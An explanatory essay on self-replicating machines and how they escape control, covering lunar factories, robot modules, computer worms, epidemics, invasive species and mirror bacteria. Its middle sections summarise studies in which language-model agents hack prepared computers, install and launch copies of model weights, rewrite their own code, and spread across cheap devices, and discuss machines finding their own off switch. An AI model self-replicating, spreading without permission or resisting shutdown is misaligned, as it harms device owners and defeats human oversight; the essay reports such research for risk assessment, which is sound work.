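The team had proposed working up to the factory in three stages. A computer with robot arms would first assemble another computer and set of arms from ready-made sections. It would then assemble those sections from individual chips, motors and gears. In the last stage, it would build the machines that make those parts. Engineers have since built simple versions of the first stage, but the third is still far off.

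The RepRap takes the opposite approach. It is a 3D printer that can print many of its own parts in plastic but can't put them together. Sells, Smith and colleagues write in *RepRap* that the other parts are standard components that people can buy anywhere. *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine* (2009), a University of Bath thesis, lists motors, cable, a heating element and some electronics among the parts that a RepRap is unlikely to make until the far future. It says that a printer that made 94 per cent of itself would count as an "assisted" self-replicator. People would still provide the power, plastic, computing and assembly.

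A later paper, also called *RepRap*, estimated that there were about 4,500 of the printers after two and a half years. If they all descended from one machine, their number doubled every two and a half months, much faster than NASA's factory. But the printers spread because people wanted them and were willing to build them. If their owners had lost interest, the growth would have stopped.

Robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology can assemble other robots from small blocks that join magnetically. The robots are made of the same blocks and look like large inchworms. They can also carry blocks to a building site and add them to a structure. A computer program calculates how many robots the job needs and assigns each one its task, so nobody has to direct the copying. But people have to make all the parts beforehand, according to Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication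 apocalypse*. Neil Gershenfeld, one of the researchers, told MIT News in 2022 that a fully autonomous version was still years away.

The robots that Columbia University announced in 2025 grow by picking up spare modules. Their makers call this "consuming" other robots, which makes them sound more alarming. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes each module as a battery-powered bar that has magnets at its ends and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. Six modules starting on a sloping carpeted track join into a flat shape, crawl off a ledge and fold up against an obstacle to form a pyramid. The pyramid then picks up a seventh module and uses it as a walking stick, which makes it about two-thirds faster downhill.

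A person at a keyboard controlled the modules throughout. The team adjusted the track over 37 attempts while the operator learned to steer, and the first pyramid formed on the sixth try after the last adjustment. The robots came closest to copying themselves when a pyramid with a walking stick reached through a slot in a platform and lifted a flat group of modules, which then closed up into a second pyramid. After the team settled on a set-up, this worked in three of ten attempts. The materials for each module cost more than $200, and the robots can't make any of those materials.

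The researchers want future robots to need less help. Hod Lipson, who runs the laboratory, argues in Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots* that people won't be able to maintain all the machines they come to rely on, so robots will have to look after themselves. Each step toward robots that can do this would raise their closure.

Robot factories have higher closure than any of these machines, but they include many people. In 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc said that robots at its new plant would build other robots almost without human labour, though it planned to employ about 100 supervisors. Two American makers of humanoid robots, Figure AI and Apptronik, said in 2025 that they would use their humanoids to help build more of them. The companies were describing their own plans, which are for help on the assembly line. A humanoid that fits arms to another humanoid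 does roughly what the MIT robots do, but with more complicated parts.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. People run this industry, so its doubling time does not measure how fast robots could replicate themselves. Most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots could do little useful work.

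The tightest limit on production is the supply of precision reducers, the gear units that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six of one kind and four of another. The world makes about three million of the first kind and two million of the second each year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else used any. Denain and Rivière expect the supply to grow, since the gears are much easier to make than chips. For now, though, humanoids depend on the same sort of precision parts that NASA's team expected to send to the Moon.

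### How fast could a robot economy double?

No single robot comes close to full closure, but the world's industry already has it. Factories and mines together make all the equipment they use, though they need human workers to do it. If robots could replace those workers, industry as a whole would become a replicator, even if no robot in it could copy itself. NASA's team expected ordinary automation to bring this about eventually, whether or not anyone tried to build self-replicating machines.

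*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast such an economy could grow. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what machines and buildings each one has. Together they show, for example, how much electricity and equipment it takes to make a tonne of aluminium. Von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such a set of industries can expand together. Binder applied the method to the 2017 tables, with robots and computer chips in place of workers.

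The result is a doubling of output about once a year. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories are no use without extra workers to run them. An automated economy could build its workers too. The time changes less than one might expect under different assumptions:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
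| NASA, lunar factory | 2 calendar years | Full closure, and each factory builds its own copy |
| Binder, fastest growth | About 1 year | Human-level AI, 2017 US methods, no new technology |
| Binder, with construction delays | Well under 2 years | As above, but new plants take time to build |
| Binder, shared output | 20 months | Half of output goes to people instead of growth |
| Binder, without fossil fuels | Nearly 2 years | Solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs |

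Binder found that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make little difference, because they are a small part of total output. But growth would start slowly because there are so few robots now. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and another two to double again.

The calculation is useful, but it depends mostly on Binder's assumption that AI can do any job a person can do, at a competitive cost. Binder says that current systems are not close to this. The tables list how much steel a factory needs, which doesn't establish whether robots could run a steelworks without people. They give the speed of the process if labour has full closure, but no evidence about when it will.

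In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a much faster possibility, in which the physical economy doubles every week. They describe three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines replicate on their own, and finally factories build things atom by atom. Weekly doubling would need something very different from today's factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant was built unusually quickly, but it still took eight months from groundbreaking to the first trial cars. Denain and Rivière put the usual time outside China at two years or more.

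### What losing control of an industry would mean

A replicator that consists of mines, power stations and chip factories can't spread unnoticed. If it takes a year to double, people have months to respond, while Freitas's airborne machines might allow only hours. People can also interrupt it in many places, by cutting off its electricity, ore, gears or chips. NASA's team thought that a factory should be easier to control than a living thing because it distributes power from a central supply, which a radio signal could switch off, while every cell in an organism produces its own energy.

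Smaller machines would be harder to stop. NASA warned that, without precautions, controlling replicators weighing between 100 kilograms and ten tonnes might become "almost physically impossible" once there were many of them. Its examples came from older proposals. The physicist Freeman Dyson had imagined solar-powered robots that multiply across the Arizona desert until they form a power station. In 1956 Edward Moore proposed barges that copy themselves at sea and bring minerals to shore. Dyson pointed out that the barges might become so crowded that they collided and their wrecks clogged the coast.

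These machines would behave much more like weeds, because each would carry its own power supply. But each would also have to contain its own chemical works and a way of making electronics. These would be hard to fit inside one machine when the chemical plants weigh a tonne apiece, and the team admitted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

A large, visible industry could instead get out of control because people depended on it. In 1980, NASA's team thought unplugging all the world's computers would already be difficult or impossible. They added that reversing the industrial revolution would kill hundreds of millions of people. If a robot economy produced most of the world's food, medicine and heating, shutting it down would cause unacceptable harm. The economy would therefore meet the test for being out of control, even if every machine in it had a working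 off switch.

Rivalry between countries could have a similar effect. Binder argues that a country which banned the robots would fall behind one that didn't, because with yearly doubling, a two-year head start means four times the production. A worldwide ban would have to cover every country that could import or build them. In this scenario, owners can still switch off their own machines, but nobody can stop the overall growth. The failure would be more political than technical, as in an arms race, but the industry could still keep expanding against the wishes of most people.

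Evolution is a smaller worry for factories than for fast replicators. NASA's team warned that machines that copied themselves at the expense of their other tasks might come to dominate. Suppose that most factories spend half their effort on useful goods and double in number every four years, while one in 500 only copies itself and doubles every two. The factories that only copy themselves would need about 36 years to match the number of the others, which would give their owners plenty of time to notice that some factories produced no useful goods.

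### Could it happen without advanced AI?

Simple machines can do some of the work of replication. The MIT robots follow programmed steps and have no artificial intelligence. Wyder and colleagues tested their modules without any control by giving them random commands in 2,000 simulated 20-minute runs. The six modules formed the flat shape in 44 per cent of the runs, helped by starting close together, but never folded it into a pyramid. The team thought longer runs would eventually produce one. Random movement can join ready-made modules, but it won't refine the ore needed to make new ones.

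A lunar factory would need much more information. NASA's team estimated that describing the whole factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Computers have been able to store that much for a long time and nobody has built the factory, so a lack of memory was not the main obstacle.

Fixed programs handle unexpected faults less well. A factory might take a year to copy itself and suffer 10,000 faults a year, of which its programmed repairs can fix 99.9 per cent, leaving ten. If each of those has a one-in-ten chance of stopping the factory for good, the factory will last about a year on average and leave about one copy. That gives it a reproduction number of one, so the population will not grow. A bacterium avoids most of this problem because it is small, has few kinds of part where a factory has thousands, and can be replaced by its neighbours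 within an hour instead of a year.

People could deal with the remaining faults, on the spot or by remote control, and NASA's team considered both. But the system would then depend on people again. Binder calculates that if robots could do 19 tasks in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The last task limits growth in the same way as the missing five per cent of the robot's parts. Production could grow a lot, but would then stop growing unless more people arrived or someone automated the task. Binder expects that someone would automate it, but until then the workers could stop the growth by refusing to work.

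A machine without advanced AI would also be poor at resisting a shutdown. NASA's team concluded that even the simplest machine able to find and disable its own off switch would have to form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs and alter its own structure or equipment. A factory that follows a fixed program can do none of these things unless its designers build in those abilities, so people could switch it off if they were willing to accept the losses.

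Lipson told Science News Explores that runaway copying isn't an issue for robots whose parts people have to make. If robots could one day make everything themselves, Lipson would want to be sure their values matched ours. For full-size machines, runaway copying and mismatched values are likely to become problems at the same time, because an AI that could run a steelworks unaided could probably also understand that people can switch it off.

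## What have self-copying programs shown?

A program can copy itself onto computers that other people have already built and supply with electricity, so it doesn't need to manufacture anything. This is why worms have escaped their makers' control many times, while self-replicating robots still depend on people for most of their parts.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, Morris wanted to show how weak network security was. He meant the worm to spread widely but use so little computing time that it wouldn't disturb anyone's work.

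To limit the number of copies, Morris made the worm check whether a computer already had one and, if so, leave it alone. But administrators could protect their computers by making them falsely report a copy. To get around this, Morris made the worm install itself anyway one in every seven times a computer reported having a copy. Restarting a computer wiped the worm from its memory, and Morris expected ordinary restarts, which happened every week or two, to clear away the extra copies.

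Under this rule, a computer that already had the worm gained an extra copy for every seven contacts from other copies. That would have done little harm with only a few contacts between restarts, but Morris badly underestimated the number. Each extra copy also made contacts, which led to more extras. At the University of Utah, the worm reached one large computer at 8:49 p.m. By 10:06, so many copies were running that nobody could start another program. The administrator killed them all at 10:20, but the worm was back by 10:41.

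The worm reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, by the usual estimate, which was a rough guess. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the worm had clogged the network and the message arrived too late to help. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and elsewhere analyzed the worm's code, and the Berkeley group had the first fixes ready within about 12 hours. By then many sites had disconnected from the network, which kept the worm out but delayed the fixes. Most of the network recovered within a few days.

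Morris did not want to cause an outbreak, and he knew how to stop this one. He lost control because of one number, which he had set so that the worm would be harder to remove.

### Slammer and Conficker

The Slammer worm, which spread on 25 January 2003, was much faster. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, by David Moore and colleagues, reports that the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, roughly ten times as fast as Freitas's hypothetical molecular machines. Within ten minutes, Slammer had reached more than 90 per cent of the computers it could infect, at least 75,000 in all.

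Each copy of Slammer sent itself to internet addresses picked at random. There were about 4.3 billion possible addresses and 75,000 vulnerable computers, so about one try in 57,000 would succeed. By the growth rule, doubling every 8.5 seconds takes an average of 0.082 successes per copy per second, or about 4,700 tries a second. Slammer could send copies this fast because it was only 376 bytes long, about as much data as 60 words of plain text.

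After about three minutes, the copies began to run short of network capacity. Together they were making 55 million tries a second, or only about 730 each if all 75,000 were running. Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic put cash machines out of service and delayed flights. Network operators then blocked the traffic. The worm existed only in memory, so restarting a computer removed it, and a patch Microsoft had published six months before the outbreak kept it from coming back.

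Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, spread more slowly but lasted for years. It infected several million Windows computers, although Microsoft had again published a patch beforehand. The infected computers checked a changing list of web addresses for new instructions. A group of security companies and internet organisations worked out the lists in advance and took over or blocked the addresses, which largely cut the makers off from their worm.

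Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten reported in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that the Conficker worm still infected nearly a million computers after six years, even though the attackers had abandoned them. National clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference, and much of the decline in infections probably came from people replacing old computers. Conficker is the closest existing example of a machine population that persists without anybody wanting it to, although the owners of the infected computers unknowingly kept it running.

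### A worm that chooses its own attacks

All three worms relied on weaknesses that their creators had chosen in advance, so they could no longer spread once people fixed those weaknesses. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm without this limit, which a group led from the University of Toronto built and tested.

The worm uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to examine each computer and plan how to attack it. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its *weights*, the numbers produced by training that it needs to run. It fits on one graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI. When the worm takes over a computer with a suitable chip, it can install the model there. On weaker machines it installs only its ordinary software, which sends requests to a computer that has the model.

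The researchers released the worm into a sealed network of 33 simulated computers, including servers, office machines and small internet-connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for a week each time, without helping the worm. On average, it took control of 23 computers and launched working copies of itself on 20. Some lines of descent reached seven generations.

About two-thirds of the worm's attacks failed. In 954 attempts, it identified the right weakness 785 times, took control 346 times and started a new copy 306 times. The most common problem was faulty attack code. But a failed attempt only delayed the worm, and other copies could try the same computer again later.

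The worm grew from one computer to about 21 in a week, doubling every 38 hours on average, which is some 16,000 times slower than Slammer. The AI gave the worm a wider choice of targets but didn't make it spread faster. This raised K in the logistic equation, the number of computers the worm could eventually occupy. Patching one weakness lowers K a great deal for an ordinary worm, but much less for a worm with AI because it can look for another way in.

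The researchers also included three computers with weaknesses that became public only after the model's training. The worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on these. The researchers had given it access to published information about the weaknesses, so it didn't have to discover them, but a real attacker could give a worm the same access. Guan and colleagues argue that such a worm could attack computers within days of a weakness being announced, before many organisations had installed the patch.

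The test network was much easier to attack than a real one. Every computer had at least one planted weakness, and none ran defensive software. The main runs also used a shared pool of graphics processors, so the worm didn't have to set up its own model as it spread. The researchers say their spreading times may be too short for that reason. In a separate test, the worm managed to set up its own model in 22 of 32 attempts. In *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026), Carly Page reported for Live Science that not all experts saw cause for panic.

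People had also done much of the difficult work, so some of the skill was theirs, as with the forum commenter's imaginary ants. Because the small model kept making mistakes when it tried to install itself, the researchers wrote tools that packaged the worm and started each copy, leaving the model to deal only with the remaining problems.

On several occasions the worm rewrote its own code after a failed attack or copy, without being instructed to improve itself. Changes that a program makes to solve a problem are probably useful far more often than random copying errors. This makes containment harder, so the researchers put every barrier outside the simulated computers, where the worm couldn't alter it.

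### Models that copy model files

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, described a similar but smaller test in *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*. An AI agent had to break into a prepared computer, install a language model there and start it with the same instructions and software. The new copy could then attack another computer.

| Model doing the work | Model it installed | Success rate |
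|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, open-weight | Its own weights | 6 to 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight and smaller | Its own weights | 33% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | Qwen weights | 33% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen weights | 81% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 installed a different model, and their own weights stayed with the companies that made them. The 81 per cent is therefore a good measure of how well a leading model can do the job, but not a success rate for self-replication.

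The reproduction number, the average number of new copies each copy makes, depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate. If each copy of Qwen3.6-27B made one attempt and then stopped, it would leave an average of 0.33 copies and the line would soon die out. With four attempts on equally weak computers, it would leave 1.3 and the population could grow. The model's spread in the real world would therefore depend on how many such computers each copy could find before somebody removed it.

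These abilities have improved quickly. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on 86 tasks related to self-replication. The models could do many of the individual steps, but the researchers found no credible threat yet. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the best success rate in Palisade's tests rose from 6 to 81 per cent in a year. In one run, a Qwen model left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Crossing borders did not make copying harder, but anyone trying to remove the copies would have to deal with four legal systems.

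Security specialists mostly objected to the choice of targets. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes one who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks than about AI getting out of control by itself. Criminals would then be the ones to start an outbreak, but Conficker shows that a worm can keep spreading after the criminals behind it lose interest.

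### Small models on television boxes

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on Anthropic's website, Zhou and Freeman (2026) wrote that small models "may be months away" from being able to copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices, such as off-brand television boxes and smart ovens. News outlets reported this less specifically in October 2026, saying that Anthropic expected self-replicating AI within months. Zhou and Freeman expected the number of copies to take days to double. Small models could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. In a simplified test, only GLM-5.2 (a very large open-weight model) and stronger models could complete the whole process. Zhou and Freeman predicted that small models would match this by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

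Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that, in the company's tests, a small model with about nine billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In a separate experiment, the researchers spread a model with about 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short words or parts of words) a second, so a 500-token plan would take more than 20 minutes to write.

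The copying test used eight simulated Android devices that the researchers had deliberately left open. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. With 744 billion parameters, it was too large to fit on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on them. None of the smaller open-weight models could finish the sequence without GLM-5.2's direction. Nobody had yet shown a small model spreading by itself across household devices.

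Michael Bailey, a security researcher at Georgia Tech who has studied worms since the early 2000s, made a related objection in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* An ordinary worm puts a complete copy of itself on each device it infects, whereas a model split across many devices would not. Bailey expects self-replicating models to appear eventually, but thinks they will mainly make existing kinds of attack cheaper. Chris Canal, who runs a company that evaluates AI models, told Engadget he would have started worrying around the summer of 2027.

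A model split across several devices could still replicate if the whole group copied itself. If 15 devices can set up the same system on another 15, the number of groups can double. But a group needs more vulnerable devices to spread than a model that fits on one device, and it may stop working if somebody unplugs a few of its devices.

The researchers based their estimate of how far such a worm might spread on Kimwolf, a hacker-controlled network of more than two million devices. The Herald's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) reports that they called the estimate rough because it relied on one type of gadget and one past outbreak. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, the worm would spread from one device to two million in about nine weeks. Defenders would have far more time than they had with Slammer. They would also have more to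 look for, since TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that each new infection could involve sending several gigabytes of model data.

### From files to physical machines

Worms show that a replicator does not need a mind to get out of control. Slammer was 376 bytes long, too small to contain a mind, and it spread faster than people could respond. Worms also show that an escape can begin with a mistake that looks like a sensible precaution. Morris worried that people would trick his worm into stopping, so he made it ignore some of the signals that should have stopped it. An engineer who wants outdoor robots to keep working through damage and false alarms could make the same mistake and build robots that also ignore a genuine order to stop.

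A worm doesn't have to build the computers it copies itself onto. Morris's worm could reach 6,000 computers in a night because people had spent years building them. Molecular machines and lunar factories would have to build every copy from raw materials, and a failed copy would waste metal and parts rather than a little computing time. Worms are therefore strong evidence of what happens once copying is easy, but very little evidence of whether it will ever be easy for physical machines.

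Worms also benefit from identical hosts. Morris's worm ran on two types of computer and Slammer attacked one company's database software, but the network had thousands of matching machines. A physical replicator in a forest or scrapyard would face more varied materials, though this matters less if it uses one common material, such as the tyre rubber or asphalt that worried Freitas. Distance is a bigger obstacle for physical replicators. Slammer could try a distant address as easily as a nearby one, so its copies avoided the crowding that slows a colony growing outwards from one place.

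Defenders have advantages online as well. They can write a patch once and send it to every computer at almost no cost, and a patched computer is usually immune to that attack for good. Trees can't be protected from machines this way. Software outbreaks are also easier to undo, because a cleaned computer still works and its owner can restore lost files from a backup, while a forest destroyed by machines has to grow again. Yet Slammer and Conficker both spread after a patch was available. A patch can be made available to everyone within a day, but some people may not install it for years, if at all.

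AI-driven worms take longer to copy than ordinary ones and can run on fewer machines. Over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, 15 gigabytes of model data would take 100 minutes to send, while Slammer would take less than a thousandth of a second. The worm also needs processors powerful enough to run its model, much as a self-copying robot needs chips it can't make. This hardware limit should weaken as ordinary devices get better processors and capable models get smaller.

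## What do epidemics and engineered life tell us?

A bacterium is in some ways a closer comparison for a runaway physical machine than a computer worm is, because it also has to build every copy of itself out of matter it finds. A virus is more like a worm, because it uses the machinery of the cells it infects. Pathogens have no minds and spread by copying themselves, and people tend to notice them late. Genetic studies suggest that HIV had been passing between people for more than half a century when doctors first described AIDS in 1981. HIV has killed over 40 million people since then, which supports Peter McCluskey's point, in the argument over Freitas's paper, that knowing about an outbreak doesn't stop it.

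### Ninety-nine days on paper

Suppose one person catches a new disease and the number of cases doubles every three days. After 99 days, the number would have doubled 33 times, to about 8.6 billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

The obvious flaw is that the disease would run out of people to infect. The simplest model of an epidemic allows for this by multiplying the copying rate, b, by the share of people who can still catch the disease:

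dI/dt = (b · S/N − d) · I

I is the number of infected people, S is the number who haven't caught the disease yet, N is the total population, and d is the rate at which infected people recover or die. If people stay infectious for five days on average, cases double every three days when the reproduction number is about 2.2. In a world of eight billion people who all mix freely, the epidemic would peak at around day 99, with 18 per cent of humanity infected at once, and would end after infecting about 83 per cent.

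So a shortage of hosts would spare roughly one person in six but hardly delay the disaster, because it only starts to slow the spread in the last couple of weeks, when a large share of people have already caught the disease.

Real epidemics slow down much earlier. On 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization (WHO) called COVID-19 a pandemic, countries had confirmed about 118,000 cases. If the count had doubled every three days, it would have passed eight billion by the end of April. By 11 March 2021 it had reached about 118 million, which is ten doublings, or one every five weeks on average. Both counts missed many infections, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

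Part of the reason is that people mostly meet the same family, friends and colleagues, so an infected person soon runs short of new people to infect, even when the rest of the country is untouched. People also stayed at home, wore masks and isolated when ill, and later they had vaccines. In the example above, cutting the reproduction number from 2.2 to 1.2 would lengthen the doubling time from three days to 17, and the 33 doublings would take about 19 months. Cutting it to 0.8 would halve the number of cases every 17 days.

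Several of these brakes would be missing in an outbreak of machines. Trees can't isolate themselves, and a tree that survives one attack doesn't become immune to the next. A disease that kills too quickly may die out because its hosts don't live long enough to infect many others, although this doesn't protect people if it spreads before symptoms appear, as COVID-19 often did. A machine that eats wood could keep replicating after the tree died. However, distance would slow machines more than it slows a disease carried by air travellers, and machines would also face Freitas's heat limit, which has no real counterpart in disease.

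### How germs have got out of laboratories

In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case of smallpox, a medical photographer named Janet Parker caught the disease at the University of Birmingham, where she worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had reached her through an air duct, though experts still dispute the route. Parker died. Her mother caught the disease but survived. Officials vaccinated and quarantined hundreds of contacts, and nobody else fell ill.

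In 2004, two researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, apparently from material that their colleagues thought they had made harmless. The virus infected nine people, one of whom died, before health workers traced and isolated everyone who might have caught it. Three years later, foot-and-mouth virus leaked from old drains at Pirbright in southern England, a site that housed a government laboratory and a vaccine factory. It infected cattle on eight farms.

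An influenza pandemic in 1977 may have been a much larger escape. Flu viruses normally change from year to year, but this one was almost identical to strains from around 1950, which is why many virologists suspect it had been stored in a freezer since then. It could have come from a laboratory accident or from a vaccine trial that went wrong.

In these cases, people had planned for containment, but the germs probably got out by a route that the plan had overlooked or treated as safe. Escapes are rare from good laboratories, but the chance of at least one grows with the number of laboratories and years. If each laboratory has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an escape each year, 50 laboratories working for 20 years have a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

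The smaller outbreaks ended because people could find the cases. Smallpox causes an unmistakable rash, and most people with SARS become ill enough to see a doctor. A machine the size of a bacterium, feeding on dead leaves in a wood, would be much harder to find.

### Rabbits on a continent and on an island

Invasive species show what happens when a population has spread too far to trace. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Victoria, Australia, released about two dozen rabbits for hunting. Their descendants spread across most of the continent within about 70 years. Western Australia built more than 3,000 kilometres of fence to keep them out, but rabbits had crossed the line of the first fence before workers finished it.

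By 1950 Australia had perhaps 600 million rabbits. Scientists then released the myxoma virus, which at first killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within two years it had cut the population to about 100 million. But milder strains spread better because their hosts lived longer, and the rabbits evolved resistance. Numbers recovered, and the country still has roughly 200 million.

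Researchers later tested a second virus in pens on Wardang Island, a few kilometres off the South Australian coast. In 1995, before they had finished, it reached the mainland, probably on flies. Few farmers complained, because it killed millions of rabbits, but people had lost control of a replicator they had chosen to reduce rabbit numbers.

People have eradicated rabbits from small islands. On Macquarie Island, which covers 128 square kilometres of the Southern Ocean, the government spent about A$25 million to remove rabbits, rats and mice. In 2011, helicopters dropped poisoned bait, which also killed more than 2,000 birds. Hunters with dogs then found 13 surviving rabbits and kept searching for more than two years after the last one before officials declared success in 2014. At the same cost per square kilometre, clearing the five million square kilometres of mainland Australia where rabbits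 live would cost about A$1 trillion.

The last few machines in a population would probably be much harder to find than the last few rabbits, which are large, leave droppings and have a scent that dogs can follow.

### A first outbreak as a pandemic scare

Freitas and Bradbury discussed sensors and clean-up machines in some detail, but said much less about how officials would decide whether to believe a first report. Some researchers have begun to write scenarios for mirror bacteria, a hypothetical kind of engineered germ. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the research organisation RAND has imagined several political and technological futures and used them to test existing oversight. These scenarios mostly concern how such an organism might come to exist. Past disease scares are a better guide to the first weeks after a machine gets loose, though only by analogy.

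The first sign might be a patch of dead plants near a factory. Drought, a fungus or a chemical spill could explain it, and each would be far more common than a runaway machine. A laboratory might find odd particles in the soil and need several days to identify them. The company that owned the factory might deny in good faith that its machines could survive outdoors.

Once the story was in the news, people would start to report brown lawns. Automatic sensors would raise false alarms too. If 10,000 sensors each ran one test a day, and one test in 100,000 gave a false positive, there would be about 36 false alarms a year. If a real escape happened once a decade, officials would see 365 false alarms for every true one.

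Checking each alarm before responding would be sensible if the machines replicated slowly. During a two-day delay, a population that doubles every three days grows to 1.6 times its size, while one that doubles every three hours grows to 65,000 times its size.

It might be worth acting on every alarm. If sealing off a site costs £10 million, and waiting would turn a real escape into a £10 billion disaster, officials should act whenever the chance of a real escape is above one in 1,000, and here it is about one in 366. But acting on every alarm would mean 36 false emergencies a year, and local people would probably stop cooperating long before a real escape.

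Quarantine would also work differently. Doctors can release people after a fixed time because most infections become apparent within a few days or weeks, while a machine could lie dormant in a lorry's tyres for as long as its parts lasted. A cordon would have to enclose everywhere the machines might have reached. If they spread one kilometre a day in every direction and nobody noticed for 20 days, that area would be about 1,260 square kilometres, and after 30 days it would be more than twice as large.

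Health authorities have overreacted to some outbreaks and responded too slowly to others. In 1976 a new swine flu killed one soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey and infected about 230 others. Fearing a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The virus never spread beyond the base, and the vaccine caused a paralysing nerve disorder in about one in 100,000 recipients. The WHO was slow to act on the West African Ebola epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned in June 2014 that the epidemic was out of control, but the WHO didn't declare an international emergency until August.

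Britain acted late against foot-and-mouth disease in 2001 and early in 2007. In 2001 the virus had reached at least 57 farms by the time vets confirmed the first case, and the government took another three days to ban the movement of livestock. Farmers and officials slaughtered more than six million animals, at a total cost of around £8 billion. In 2007 officials imposed a ban on the day they confirmed the virus from Pirbright. Part of the difference in outcome was luck, because farmers had moved far fewer sheep around the country in 2007. But quick action has a political drawback, because the threat can look like a false alarm after a successful response.

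The word "pandemic" could mislead people. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments use analogies carefully and prepare for misunderstandings. People who heard of a "machine pandemic" might put on masks and ask about vaccines, when the useful advice would be not to move soil or vehicles.

### Frog cells that make more clusters

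Engineered life is a closer comparison to self-replicating machines than natural disease is, because people design it. In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston and two colleagues reported that "xenobots", small clusters of living frog cells, could make more of themselves. Each cluster swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface. When the researchers put some in a dish of loose frog cells, the moving clusters happened to push the loose cells into piles. The larger piles stuck together and, after about five days, became new clusters that could swim and make piles of their own.

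The process soon died out. Round clusters produced two further generations at most. A computer search found that C-shaped clusters would gather cells better, and these lasted up to four generations. Each generation tended to be smaller than the one before and so made smaller piles, until the piles were too small to turn into swimmers. The clusters also couldn't eat. They lived for a couple of weeks on the food stored in their cells, and the researchers had to supply the loose cells they gathered.

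In *Biological Robots*, Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues describe the result as a robot that powers, steers, repairs and replicates itself. Kriegman adds that making one was a matter of sculpting the right material into the right shape. That is fair, but most of the ability was already in the material. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* explains that the cells have the standard frog genome, which would normally produce a tadpole. The clusters have no plan of their own to copy. The offspring of a C-shaped cluster are round, so an improvement in shape doesn't pass to the next generation, and natural selection has little to act on.

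Xenobots are therefore mindless replicators with very low closure, much like the DNA robots that join ready-made plates. They would not spread in a pond, because a pond has no supply of loose frog cells.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules of life can take two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once.

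For some years, biologists were excited about making mirror bacteria. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a 2019 workshop where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists picked them as an idea the US National Science Foundation should fund. John Glass, who was there, recalled that "everybody" thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist was in the room. The foundation awarded $4 million to one group that year. Around the same time, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to study the risks and took the problem to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford. Relman asked leading experts to find the flaw in the argument that mirror bacteria were dangerous, and none could.

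In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life, warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium might infect a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They also could not rule out that it would invade many ecosystems (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*).

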